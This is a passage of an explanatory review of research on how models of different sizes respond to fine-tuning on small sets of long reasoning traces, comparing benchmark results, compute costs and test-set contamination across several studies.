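| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | s1 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO | 16.5 | 57.1 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
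| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 92.2 |

The traces clearly harmed Phi-4-Mini. It solved only one or two fewer problems on AIME 2024, but on MATH-500 it solved 70 fewer after the LIMO traces and 124 fewer after the s1 traces. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 36.9% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the limited capacity of small models. But capacity cannot be a fixed barrier, because the same 3.8B model, Phi-4-Mini, later reached 57.5% on AIME 2024 with a recipe that used far more traces. Training on a thousand traces was a poor way to elicit the long reasoning it was capable of.

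The results at 7B are mixed. The LIMO traces raised the MATH-500 score by 12.6 points and the AMC 2023 score from 52.5% to 56.3%. The s1 traces raised the MATH-500 score by 3.4 points but lowered the AMC 2023 score to 42.5%. Neither set helped on AIME 2024. Some of the gain on MATH-500 may come from learning the answer format, since the student was a base model.

Before training, the 7B model and Ye and colleagues' 32B model had almost the same score on AIME 2024, 16.7% and 16.5%. Training on the LIMO traces then added 40 points to the larger model's score and nothing to the smaller one's. Different groups measured the two models under different conditions, but such a large difference in gains suggests that a model's starting score is a poor guide to how much a few traces will help.

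Qwen2.5-Math-7B also had more ability than the traces brought out. Li, Zou and Liu trained it with RL on 1,389 problems from MATH, and it reached 32.5% on AIME 2024 and 78.0% on MATH-500. Choosing those problems took a lot of compute, because it involved tracking how the model's success on each of 8,523 problems changed during RL. Even with 1,389 problems chosen at random, RL gave 25.8% on AIME 2024. On the other benchmarks, though, RL on random problems was hardly better than the LIMO traces, scoring 66.0% against 65.0% on MATH-500 and the same on AMC 2023. The traces therefore failed at 7B only on the hardest problems.

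These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size, because the three students come from two developers and differ in their training data and in how much post-training they had already had. Only the experiments within one model family hold most of these factors constant.

### Is there a sharp threshold?

Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, describe a sharp threshold in size. They trained eight models on about 1,000 traces and added a generated persona description, often unrelated to the problem, to each question. Using these descriptions in both training and testing changed the average AIME score by roughly −1 to +6 points in models of 1.5B to 8B, and raised it by more than 10 points at 32B. But they tested no model between 8B and 32B, so the gain could instead rise steadily across that range. The 29-trace experiment similarly tested no model between 7B and 32B.

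The choice of benchmark can also make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in 2023 about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly as models grow. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case, an all-or-nothing score can jump even if the probability of correct reasoning rises smoothly with model size.

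A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that a solution needs 50 steps, that the model gets each step right with probability q, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. Then

probability of a correct answer = q^50

If q rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.5% to 8% to 61%. Small gains in the reliability of each step therefore take the model from almost never solving the problem to usually solving it. AIME gives no credit for partial work, and its solutions tend to be long. In Li, Yue and colleagues' results, the advantage of long traces at 32B was 30 points on AIME but only 2.4 on MATH, as one would expect if part of the apparent jump came from the test.

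The objection does not rule out all size effects. A coarse score can hide an improvement, but it cannot easily turn one into a large loss, and Phi-4-Mini lost 14 to 25 points on a benchmark where it had started at 72%. Smoother measures also don't always remove a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and that probability also began to rise only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Because those experiments concern pretraining, they show that real thresholds can exist, but not that there is one for eliciting reasoning with a few traces.

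The table of long-chain gaps is still the best evidence on the shape of the trend with model size, because it includes the most sizes. The gap in points dips between 0.5B and 1.5B, partly because the smallest student's score was too low to fall much. The ratio of the two scores changes more steadily. The score after long traces was 76% of the score after short solutions at 0.5B, 79% at 1.5B, 93% at 3B, 104% at 7B, 109% at 14B and 123% at 32B, with no special change where the ratio passes 100%. The Llama ratios also rise up to 8B, from 81% to 112%, and then slip to 107% at 70B.

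The crossing point also seems to depend on the training set. At 7B, 29 traces did little or nothing, and about 1,000 traces helped a mathematics-specialised model on some benchmarks. With several thousand, long traces slightly outperformed short solutions. These studies differ in other ways, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of the number of traces. The kind of trace matters too. Huang and Guo found that for models up to 8B, the carefully selected LIMO traces did as well as or better than a barely filtered sample of the same size, but at 32B the barely filtered sample did better on AIME.

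Shorter traces can help much smaller models. Yu and colleagues trained a 1.7B base model on 512 of them and saw a clear gain, although some of it may be format learning. No single parameter count marks the threshold, since a 1.7B model can be above it for a few hundred fairly short solutions while a 7B model is below it for 29 long ones.

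## Can a better recipe make small models benefit?

Small models can learn long reasoning, but the recipes that work best for them use tens of thousands of traces, often followed by RL, so they no longer count as cheap elicitation. Small models often get worse after training on a few thousand traces, and some models below 2 billion parameters stayed at or below their starting scores in mathematics even after much longer training. A remedy that requires less training is to mix long traces with short solutions. This works better than either kind of data alone, but its developers did not compare the results with the model's scores before this training.

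### More traces

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 traces. Each trace was a correct solution by DeepSeek R1 to a different mathematics problem. They averaged the scores over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

Training on 8,000 traces lowered scores in all three model families tested. Google's Gemma-3-1B fell furthest, to about a quarter of its original 24%, and even the 14B Qwen2.5 model dropped from 50% to 45%. Larger training sets raised the scores again, and the larger models recovered with fewer traces. The 14B model was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000, while the 1.5B Qwen model needed 32,000 to get slightly past its starting score. Two models never regained their starting scores. After 220,000 traces, the 0.5B Qwen model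 scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

Most of the small-model failure at 8,000 traces was therefore reversible, at least down to 1.5B. But 32,000 traces is more than thirty times the usual limit for cheap elicitation, and at 1.5B, training on that many gave almost no improvement over no training at all.

These runs also differed in batch size and in the number of passes over the data. Luo and colleagues trained on the 8,000 traces four times in batches of 8, for about 4,000 weight updates, and on the 220,000 traces twice in batches of 128, for about 3,400. Each update in the smallest run averaged over one sixteenth as many traces at the same learning rate, so it was much noisier. Some of the damage at 8,000 traces may come from these noisy updates, and a gentler run on the same traces might have done less harm. That would also help explain why a 14B model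 got worse on 8,000 traces when a 32B model had improved greatly on 817, although the traces and the models differed too.

### Length before accuracy

Luo and colleagues argue that scores fall because a model first picks up the most visible feature of the traces, the writer's habit of stopping to reconsider. This makes its answers much longer, and each additional step is another chance to make a mistake.

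For the first step, they counted how many MATH-500 answers contained reflection, such as rechecking a result. An answer counted only if both a keyword search and a language model identified it as reflective. In the Qwen models, the share of reflective answers rose from below 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 traces. At 1.5B and 3B, these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

For the second step, they wrote 400 arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each, which need no mathematical insight and almost no interpretation. After the 7B Qwen model was trained on 8,000 traces, its accuracy on these problems fell by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Accuracy recovered with more traces.

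One of the problems was (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which equals 11,440. Before training, the 3B model solved it in a few lines. After training on 8,000 traces, it wrote more than 5,000 tokens and answered 11,430. It had calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, and when it checked its work, it repeated the mistake and accepted the result. The version trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work several times, but its checks were correct and it got the right answer.

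Longer reasoning seems to do harm mainly when the model checks its work poorly. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 60 steps only 55% of the time. If its checks repair four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and it completes 60 steps correctly 89% of the time. That is nearly as reliable as 10 steps without checking, and the longer attempt may also find solutions that a short one would miss.

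The arithmetic test does not prove that length causes the errors, because fine-tuning changed both and could have damaged the model's arithmetic directly. Luo and colleagues also capped answers at 16,384 tokens, so some failures on the competition benchmarks may be unfinished answers.

### Training for longer

A similar dip appears within a single training run. Ren, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026) fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct long traces generated by Qwen3-32B. They trained for eight epochs with a batch size of 256, a total of 640 updates, and tested the models along the way. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base during training.

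| Updates | Traces seen, with repeats | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 5,120 | 68.2 | 25.7 | 28.3 | 22,900 |
| 40 | 10,240 | 88.3 | 38.0 | 39.2 | 7,400 |
| 80 | 20,480 | 91.3 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 6,300 |
| 160 | 40,960 | 93.7 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 5,500 |
| 640 | 163,840 | 95.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 5,300 |

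After 20 updates, the 14B model wrote twenty times as much as before and scored lower on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Its answers then became shorter and its scores rose, so anyone who had tested it only after 20 updates would have concluded that long traces harm a model of this size. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern with three random seeds, and also with traces from DeepSeek R1 or traces about programming. The training also weakened the model's refusals, raising the share of harmful requests it fully complied with from 20.0% to 53.7%.

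Ren and colleagues propose answer length as a rough sign of how far training has progressed. Very long answers suggest that a model is still copying the look of the traces, and shrinking answers suggest that it has begun to use them well. Length is easy to measure without knowing the correct answers, but it is ambiguous late in training. When they doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for sixteen passes, scores eventually fell and answers grew longer again.

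Repeating a few traces helped the 14B model more than seeing many traces once. Two copies of the model each received 640 updates in batches of 32. One went through about 2,500 traces eight times and scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA Diamond. The other went through all 20,480 traces once and scored 48.0% and 46.8%. The full run, with eight passes through all 20,480, reached 66.0% and 63.3%, so using eight times as many traces for the same number of passes added only 4.3 and 3.4 points.

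This is encouraging for cheap elicitation because a small set of traces can improve a model substantially if training repeats it enough times. It also complicates the account in *Through the Valley*, where a 14B model performed worse after four passes through 8,000 traces. The two 14B models come from different generations of Qwen, and only one had been instruction-tuned. Training also differed: Luo and colleagues made about six times as many updates with a quarter of the batch size. Neither study shows which difference matters most.

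### The same training at four sizes

Repetition worked at 14B, but Ren and colleagues did not compare it with variety in smaller models. They did run the full eight-pass recipe on four Qwen3 base models. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after training. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Tokens per AIME answer after training |
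|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 5.7 → 5.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 29,900 |
| 4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 23,200 |
| 8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 19,200 |
| 14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 14.7 → 66.0 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 16,900 |

The three larger models started within 4 points of one another on AIME 2024 and finished 35 points apart. The 1.7B model gained nothing in mathematics. Its MATH-500 score fell to 42.9% after 40 updates, then returned to roughly its starting level.

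Ren and colleagues describe the 1.7B model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks, but its MMLU-Pro score rose by almost 12 points. Long reasoning probably did not cause that rise. When they trained another copy on the same data with the thinking removed, leaving only the short solutions, MMLU-Pro rose slightly more, to 35.6%. Both copies may only have learned to give their answers in the expected form. The short solutions did not help in mathematics either, but they did no harm. The copy trained on them scored 59.5% on MATH-500, and its AIME 2024 score did not change.

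The long-trace copy seems to have stayed in the phase of very long answers. On AIME 2024 its answers averaged 29,900 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many of them probably reached it before finishing. In one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it hit the limit, so a higher limit would not have helped there.

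Ren and colleagues looked for what the small model had failed to learn by comparing the probabilities that the trained 1.7B and 14B models gave to each token in 11 long training traces. The 14B model gave the actual token a higher probability 89% of the time. The gap was often largest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", and next largest on mathematical terms. Small models readily learn to write "wait", as the studies of style showed, but they are apparently much worse at predicting where a good solver would write it. Eleven traces are a small sample, and the models had trained on traces from this set, so the comparison partly measures how well each model remembered them.

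The same kind of training can look far more successful when a model's starting score is low. Under Ren and colleagues' recipe, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base went from 3.9% to 38.0% on MATH-500. But before training, its answers averaged 29,200 tokens and were mostly rambling, so much of the gain probably came from learning to finish. Its AIME 2024 score rose only from 0.7% to 1.3%. Format learning may also explain part of the 20-point gain that Yu and colleagues measured in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that gained nothing here. Yu and colleagues also used much shorter traces, which may have suited the model better.

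The recipe moved the point at which long traces help to somewhere between 1.7B and 4B parameters in this family. This result does not show that 1.7B is too small for every recipe. Luo and colleagues' 1.5B model exceeded its starting score after training on 32,000 different problems, more than Ren and colleagues used.

### Mixing long and short traces

If long traces are too hard for a small model to learn from, training on fewer of them may work better. Li, Yue and colleagues had found that small students did better with short solutions than with long traces, so they tried mixing one long trace with every four short solutions. They also tried a second mixture with no long traces, which had one solution from a strong teacher for every four from a weak teacher. The table shows the results for the 3B Qwen student, averaged over the same five mathematics benchmarks as before.

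| Training data | MATH (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | 56.2 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| Short solutions only | 61.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 |
| One long trace to four short solutions | 64.7 | 45.0 | 45.9 |
| Strong and weak teachers, one to four | 65.8 | 42.5 | 45.8 |

The student trained on the first mixture sometimes tried an alternative approach, as in the long traces, but did not go on indefinitely. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, about twice as long as after training on short solutions alone and just over a third as long as after training on long traces alone. The 3B Llama student also did best with this mixture, averaging 35.1%, two points higher than with short solutions alone.

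The two mixtures scored almost the same in the Qwen student, so it is doubtful that the long traces caused the gains. Variety in the solutions may have been enough. Li, Yue and colleagues also chose the ratio by comparing several on these same benchmarks, so the averages are slightly inflated. The gain on AMC 2023 is only three problems, but the gain on MATH, a much larger test, is harder to attribute to chance.

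A more serious problem is that Li, Yue and colleagues compared kinds of training data with one another but did not report how the students scored before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the main comparisons with the published data and added those scores in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. In most cases, training had made the student worse, whichever teacher wrote the solutions. When short solutions appeared to suit small models better, they had often just lowered the scores less.

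Kajitsuka and colleagues have not settled why the students' scores on MATH-500 fell after training. Scores fell less in runs with fewer weight updates, which suggests that some students were trained too hard. They also found that one remedy from earlier work had looked effective largely because its settings led to fewer updates. A fair test of a mixture would have to keep the number of updates equal and include the untrained model. The instruction-tuned students had probably already received much better mathematics training, so a few thousand textbook-style solutions could teach them little.

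### The capacity gap outside mathematics

These comparisons rest on the idea of a capacity gap, in which a student learns less well from a teacher far more capable than itself. Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that such gaps occur but doubt that they should usually decide the choice of teacher. They also object that the earlier experiments by Li, Yue and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the harder ones that only the stronger teacher could solve. Their other objection is that those experiments included students larger than their teachers, which defeats the usual purpose of distillation.

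For their own test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose tasks on which the students had more to learn. Of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, they kept the 15 on which the teachers outscored the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. Each task had only about 150 training problems. For each teacher, they used every problem that teacher solved. They tested whether the weaker teacher produces better students at the smallest sizes and loses that advantage as the students get larger.

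Training now beat the untrained students in most cases. In the comparison between long traces and short solutions, it helped consistently on 10 of the 15 tasks, and the capacity-gap pattern appeared on only two of those 10. Even the 0.5B student did better with long traces than with short solutions at every output token limit Kajitsuka and colleagues tried. The pattern was more common when the two teachers differed in size rather than in length of reasoning. In that comparison, it appeared on 8 of 11 tasks.

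These results contradict the view that small models cannot use long traces. However, many of the tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them, follow a procedure that hardly changes from one problem to the next. The small students may have learned one procedure per task, as with the fixed-procedure tasks that Pang and colleagues studied, without becoming better at reasoning generally. The evidence on any single task is also limited, because each test set had about 100 problems and most results come from one run.

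The stronger teacher was better largely because it could solve more problems. On the two tasks where it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many solutions as the weaker one, its advantage mostly vanished when Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both teachers the same problems. The number of correct solutions may therefore matter more to a small student than their sophistication.

### Small models after heavy training

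A model that looks worse after fine-tuning may still be better prepared for RL. Luo and colleagues ran RL on Qwen models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, each from three starting points: the original model, the model fine-tuned on 8,000 long traces, and the model fine-tuned on 128,000. The RL used about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each problem and a reward for a correct final answer.

Models fine-tuned on 8,000 traces stayed behind those that had not been fine-tuned on traces throughout RL, while models fine-tuned on 128,000 improved fastest and finished well ahead at all three sizes. The gain was most striking in the 0.5B model, which fine-tuning on the long traces had left below its original score. After RL it scored 13% above that original score and more than 60% above its score just before RL. The long traces had evidently helped the model in a way that its score straight after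 fine-tuning did not show.

Other developers have taken 1.5B models further. Luo and colleagues cite DeepScaleR, which was distilled on more than 100,000 long traces and then trained with RL. Its developers reported that it surpassed o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. As with Phi-4-Mini, small size did not prevent long reasoning when the model had enough training.

The better recipe takes far more compute than cheap elicitation. Luo and colleagues' RL experiments took about 5,000 GPU-hours in total, while Muennighoff and colleagues trained their 32B model on 1,000 traces in 7 GPU-hours. So much training also makes it hard to say that the ability was already in the model. RL can only reward solutions that the model sometimes finds, but training on 128,000 worked solutions can teach it a good deal of mathematics.

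### Would a larger model be the better use of compute?

Someone with a fixed budget could also spend it on a larger model. Ren and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, using two standard approximations for the number of arithmetic operations:

fine-tuning compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

answering compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Fine-tuning the 1.7B model for eight passes through the traces takes about as much compute as fine-tuning the 14B model for one, since 8 × 1.7 = 13.6. After eight passes, the 1.7B model scored 56.2% on MATH-500 and 5.0% on AIME 2024. In a separate single-pass run, the 14B model scored 90.5% and 44.3%. It also beat the 4B model's eight-pass scores of 86.2% and 30.7% with less than half the fine-tuning compute. Judged by fine-tuning compute alone, the larger model is the better choice.

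This leaves out pretraining, which takes more compute for a larger model, though anyone who downloads an open model doesn't have to do it. It also leaves out the compute needed to run the model, and reducing that is the main reason for wanting a small one. The next table gives estimates of this compute, in trillions of operations per answer, for models trained on either the long traces or the short solutions extracted from them. The 14B short-solution figures come from three quarters of the way through training.

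| Model and training data | MATH-500 (%) | Compute per answer | AIME 2024 (%) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, long traces | 56.2 | 57 | 5.0 | 102 |
| 4B, long traces | 86.2 | 61 | 30.7 | 186 |
| 8B, short solutions | 77.4 | 15 | 13.3 | 75 |
| 14B, short solutions | 81.5 | 25 | 17.0 | 101 |
| 8B, long traces | 90.1 | 106 | 47.7 | 307 |
| 14B, long traces | 95.1 | 148 | 66.0 | 473 |

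At 1.7B, long reasoning is an inefficient use of compute. The 14B model with short solutions uses the same compute per AIME answer and solves more than three times as many problems, and on MATH-500 it uses less compute and is far more accurate. At 4B, the choice depends on the difficulty of the problems. The 4B model with long traces beats the 14B model with short solutions by 5 points on MATH-500 for about two and a half times the compute, and by 14 points on AIME 2024 for less than twice the compute. These estimates slightly favour long answers because they ignore how compute per token grows with the length of the text. They also ignore memory use, where small models have an advantage.

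On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the 8B model trained on short solutions scored 45.1% with about 1,800 tokens per answer. The 4B model trained on long traces scored 37.9% with about 18,800 tokens, which takes roughly five times as much compute per answer even though the model is half the size. Long reasoning can make up for size in mathematics, where a model can often work out what it does not remember, but it seems to compensate less when the answer depends on facts the larger model is more likely to know.

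## Do models of equal size respond alike?

Models with the same number of parameters can respond very differently to the same traces, and a smaller model sometimes gains much more than a larger one. The differences seem to come from what each model has already learned, including subject knowledge and habits such as checking its work. On popular benchmarks, memorization may also contribute, because some models saw test problems during pretraining. But models of similar size still differ on problems they cannot have seen.

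### Two 32B models, one set of traces

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its predecessor, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 LIMO traces. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% and 94.8%.

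These are final scores, and Ye and colleagues give no starting scores for Qwen1.5. Qwen2.5 started at 79.4% on MATH-500, well above Qwen1.5's final score, and gained 15 points from the traces. If Qwen1.5 started at about 45%, it gained as much. The MATH-500 results therefore cannot show that the traces helped Qwen1.5 less.

AIME 2024 is more informative. Qwen1.5 ended at 10%, so it gained at most 10 points there, while Qwen2.5 gained 41. But points are a crude measure near zero, and the traces could still have made each of Qwen1.5's steps much more reliable. If we again assume that a solution needs 50 steps and that one wrong step spoils it, Qwen2.5's rise from 16.5% to 57.1% means that its error rate per step fell from 3.5% to 1.1%. If Qwen1.5 had reached its score of 10% by cutting its error rate by the same proportion, it would have started below 0.1%, which would be indistinguishable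 from zero on a 30-problem test.

The comparison shows that 32 billion parameters are not enough for training on these traces to produce strong competition mathematics. It is weaker evidence that pretraining made the difference, because both models had also been post-trained, probably in different ways. The traces may also have suited Qwen2.5 better. Some of the candidate solutions Ye and colleagues collected came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and fine-tuned versions of it, so part of the training set may have resembled what that model would write anyway.

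### Specialists and base models

Li, Yue and colleagues also compared models of equal size. The general instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 7.1 points lower after training on long traces than after training on short solutions. This gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which specialises in mathematics. The specialist also benefited more from a stronger teacher. Both results fit the researchers' suspicion that small students lack domain knowledge.

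A model with extensive mathematics training may change little whichever solutions it is trained on, so a narrower gap does not show that long traces helped the specialist. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that this training data usually lowered students' scores, which makes that explanation more plausible.

In the other comparison, small base models had a larger gap than their instruction-tuned versions. Both versions have the same size and pretraining, so post-training must have prepared the instruction-tuned models in some way, perhaps through practice in writing solutions step by step, or only in finishing an answer. Earlier post-training may therefore also change the threshold, a factor the Less-Is-More hypothesis doesn't include.

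### Traces from an arithmetic game

Ren and colleagues separated reasoning procedure from mathematical knowledge by training models on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Players try combinations, check the results and backtrack, but they need no mathematics beyond arithmetic.

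Ren and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write long traces for 20,000 of these puzzles and trained three base models on the traces. That is far too many traces to count as cheap elicitation, but the experiment tests what a model needs to apply a procedure in another subject. InternLM2.5-20B, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the largest of the three models and had the lowest scores before training. The table compares the puzzle traces with the two kinds of mathematics data from Ren and colleagues' other experiments.

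| Model | Test | Before (%) | Countdown traces (%) | Short maths solutions (%) | Long maths traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 76.8 | 87.6 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 77.8 | 91.5 | 82.4 | 95.1 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | MATH-500 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 26.0 | 13.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 41.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 |
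| InternLM2.5-20B | AIME 2024 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 16.7 |

In the 14B Qwen model, the game traces produced about four fifths of the MATH-500 gain and about half of the AIME gain that long mathematics traces produced. In the larger InternLM model, they produced almost none of either gain. Long mathematics traces raised InternLM's MATH-500 score by 27 points, so the model could learn from long reasoning, but it seems to have required mathematical content, which the game traces lacked.

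Ren and colleagues' explanation is that searching, backtracking and checking help a model only if it has enough prior knowledge to apply them to. One example is the problem of finding the radius of the largest circle that fits inside a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. A solver who knows Heron's formula can calculate the triangle's area, 84, and divide it by half the perimeter, 21, to get a radius of 4. Checking the area also takes knowledge, for example that drawing a perpendicular from a corner to the opposite side gives a second way to calculate it. A solver who knows none of this can backtrack repeatedly and still have no better approach to try. In Countdown, by contrast, the rules supply every possible move.

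The difference between the models is much smaller outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the game traces added 6.3 points for the 14B Qwen model, 3.7 for the 8B one and 4.5 for InternLM. InternLM therefore did not simply fail to learn the procedure. It may have lacked mathematical knowledge in particular, as the explanation implies, or the Qwen models may have had an unfair advantage on the mathematics tests.

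### Habits of checking and backtracking

Models of equal size also differ in how they tend to approach problems. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two 3B base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, where mathematical knowledge matters little. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of RL on the game, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

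Gandhi and colleagues then looked for four habits in the models' answers: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four much more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than even Llama-3.1-70B. The 70B model generally used the habits more than Llama-3.2-3B did, so size helped within the Llama family, but it still seldom backtracked.

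Such a difference matters for RL because no reward can reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. After the same RL, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well, much like the wrong-answer traces in Yu and colleagues' experiments. When placeholder tokens replaced the reasoning, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

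Those solutions came from the same game as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to instil the habits with more general text. From OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, they made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the habits and one from documents that showed almost none. They used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both sets in the same format of question, thought and answer. RL brought Llama to about the same level as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but improved it only a little after further pretraining on the second.

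The second set is a good control because it had as much mathematical text as the first and came from the same rewriting model, so the habits themselves are the most likely cause of the difference. Adding them also took little data. The 8.3 million tokens are less than twice the combined length of the 1,000 traces that Muennighoff and colleagues used.

If a few million tokens can supply the habits, Qwen1.5 probably didn't lack them after training on the LIMO traces, which contained a great deal of checking. Its low AIME score is more likely due to missing knowledge or unreliable steps. But Gandhi and colleagues report these gains only for Countdown, and Llama might not have caught up with Qwen on problems that require more mathematics.

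### Remembered problems

Many of the comparisons in this field use Qwen models and public mathematics benchmarks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that such results may be unreliable because the models saw the problems in pretraining. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem's text and had it continue. A model can rarely guess the exact wording of a problem it has never seen, so an exact match suggests that it memorized the problem. The table shows how often models reproduced the remaining text exactly.

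| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 33.3 | 0.0 |

The Qwen models' training data clearly included many of the older problems. Among the Qwen3 base models, the larger ones had memorized more, so contamination could exaggerate the effect of size as well as differences between families.

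Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to have memorized AIME 2024 problems and their answers. Given complete problems, it answered 18.3% correctly on average over 16 attempts. Given only the first 40% of each problem, it answered 14.2% correctly. On AIME 2025, its score fell from 6.9% with complete problems to zero with partial ones. Most of its AIME 2024 score may therefore come from memory. That could explain why it began with almost the same AIME 2024 score as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but only the 32B model gained from the LIMO traces.

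Further training can also make a model better at recalling what it has memorised. Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which RL rewarded answers at random. Such rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 considerably. They had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. Much of Qwen's gain came from adapting to the chat template, the fixed layout that marks the user's and the model's turns. Before RL, Qwen scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without.

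On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards worked on MATH-500 by bringing out memorised answers. This evidence is indirect, because long arithmetic expressions are not just newer than competition problems but also different in kind. A model could have habits that help with one kind of problem but not the other.

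The same experiment also shows a difference between models that memorization cannot explain. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on the new arithmetic problems than its best of 16 attempts before training. The slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Wu and colleagues accept that Qwen is probably stronger at mathematics, and dispute only that this strength is why random rewards worked.

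### Tests on newer problems

Newer competitions give a fairer test. *MathArena* (2025) finds that many models did better on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results would predict, often by 10% to 20%. But a web search also found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems, though these were mostly easy and did not change the overall results.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested many published models under the same conditions, running each model ten times on each AIME contest. In these tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 12.3% to 19.0% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 21.0% on AIME 2025 after training on the 1,000 questions from *s1* with R1's traces. The gain was larger on the newer contest, whereas one would expect a smaller gain there if the traces had mainly helped the model recall memorised answers.

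This also shows two models of the same size responding differently. Traces for the same 1,000 questions had not raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score at all. That model has more specialised training in mathematics, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause. A simpler cause may be the limit on the length of its answers. The retest allowed the Qwen2.5-Math models only 4,096 tokens per answer because of their architecture, compared with 32,768 for the others. The original *s1* traces averaged about 4,700 tokens, so the model may have had too little room to benefit from long reasoning.

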